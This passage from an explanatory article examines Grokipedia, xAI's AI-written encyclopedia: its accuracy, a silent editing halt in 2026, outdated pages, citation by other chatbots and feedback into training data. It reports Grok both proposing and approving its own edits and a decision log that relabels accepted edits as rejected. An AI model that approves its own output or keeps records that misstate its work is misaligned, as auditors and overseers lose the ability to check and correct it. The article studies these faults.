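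Specialists have also found good articles. *Analyzing the Mistakes in Grokipedia's Entry for Alliterative Verse* (stratofanatic, 2025), by a hobbyist who writes about modern alliterative poetry, found no hallucinations in the entry. It called the entry surprisingly accurate "but also dangerously almost accurate", because its mistakes were too subtle for most readers to notice. Triedman and Mantzarlis preferred Grokipedia's entry on the actress Ellen David, which puts her roles into a table where Wikipedia has one very long sentence.

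DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, fault the way xAI runs the site but describe many of its articles as well structured and thorough. They think an AI-assisted encyclopedia could cover important events and people more widely and deeply if it were done well, particularly with humans involved.

### Five months without an edit

Readers can suggest changes to Grokipedia, but Grok decides which to accept. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reported that by early 2026 Grok was also making most of the suggestions, so the same model was proposing and approving edits. Decisions typically took about three minutes.

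On 24 April 2026 the editing stopped, and xAI made no announcement. DiResta and Robertson first noticed that some suggestions had been waiting for more than six weeks. To test whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, they submitted a simple update about SpaceX's stock market flotation, and it stayed in the queue too. They then looked at 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found 13,002 suggestions still waiting and no decisions from the previous three months. To rule out silent changes, they compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April, and none of the article text had changed. Spam couldn't explain the halt, because 97% of all submissions were factual updates, and Grok had been accepting about three-quarters of those.

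They also found that the log of past decisions had changed. Grok appears to have rewritten much of the encyclopedia on 14 March. The software then relabelled many accepted edits as rejected because the passages they were attached to had disappeared. The page on the actress Prunella Scales had ten accepted edits from launch week. Nine now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include the requested changes. An auditor who relied on the log would therefore be wrong about which corrections Grok had made.

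SpaceXAI started accepting edits again in late September. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, report a check of Grokipedia's pages on ten countries that had changed leaders since April. Eight of the pages gave the wrong head of government. The United Kingdom article still named Keir Starmer as prime minister more than two months after Andy Burnham took over, while Wikipedia's editors had updated theirs the same day. The SpaceX page mentioned the June flotation near the top but described it as a future event further down. Comparing those two paragraphs is enough to detect the contradiction, without any outside source.

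### Back into other models

Errors in Grokipedia can reach people who never visit it. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis by the marketing-software company Ahrefs, which counted about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in the answers of AI systems, mostly ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had roughly 25 million, about 70 times as many. During the halt, a chatbot that relied on Grokipedia for the name of a head of government could give one that was months out of date.

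Grokipedia's claims can also get into training data, either directly from the site or through web pages that quote a chatbot. Much of Grok's own knowledge came from Wikipedia, as Prospect points out. A later model could therefore be trained on the same claim three times, from Wikipedia, Grokipedia and a blog post that quotes a chatbot, even though all three copies come from a single original. Nobody has measured how often this happens, and 356,000 citations are few compared with everything that chatbots produce.

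It is unknown whether Grokipedia has been used to train Grok. In June 2025 Musk linked the retraining plan to Grok 3.5 or Grok 4. The company has since released Grok 4 and Grok 4.5 without publishing evidence that it trained either on a rewritten corpus, and there is no such evidence for Grok 5, the planned successor. The company may have a larger rewritten corpus that it keeps private, but Grokipedia doesn't look central to its plans. According to The Next Web's *Elon Musk’s AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating*, Musk used to post about Grokipedia constantly but did not mention it on X between February and early August 2026, and the company did not answer questions about the halt in updates.

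### Which faults would another developer share?

Some of Grokipedia's problems come from choices that another company could easily make differently. It could exclude Stormfront and the generator's own conversations as sources, publish its instructions, and keep a stable log. It could also start with Wikipedia's weakest articles and leave the best ones alone.

Neglect partly explains the outdated pages, but any rewritten corpus would also go out of date, because the world changes after the text is written. Adding dates to claims would help, because a sentence like "Keir Starmer was prime minister in April 2026" will stay true.

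The cause of the slant is harder to identify. The sympathy for the economic right may reflect xAI's instructions or Grok's training. Koch and Posztos suggest that the stretching in both directions may come from a model writing about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. They say they can't tell whether other companies' models would do the same, so even a developer with no political motive would need to test for it.

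Two faults seem inherent in the method Musk described. First, a generator asked to add missing context has to make new claims, and an article eight times as long as Wikipedia's gives it many more chances to be wrong. Second, the label "fact-checked by Grok" adds little assurance, because whatever led Grok to merge two men called Bill Adair could also lead it to approve the result. These faults don't rule out a more cautious version, in which the generator changes only claims it can show to be wrong and a separate verifier checks each change.

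The published comparisons also rarely count the Wikipedia errors that Grok corrected. They mostly count what it copied, added or distorted. Semnani and colleagues had already collected confirmed contradictions in Wikipedia, and looking up the same facts in Grokipedia would show how many of those contradictions Grok had fixed.
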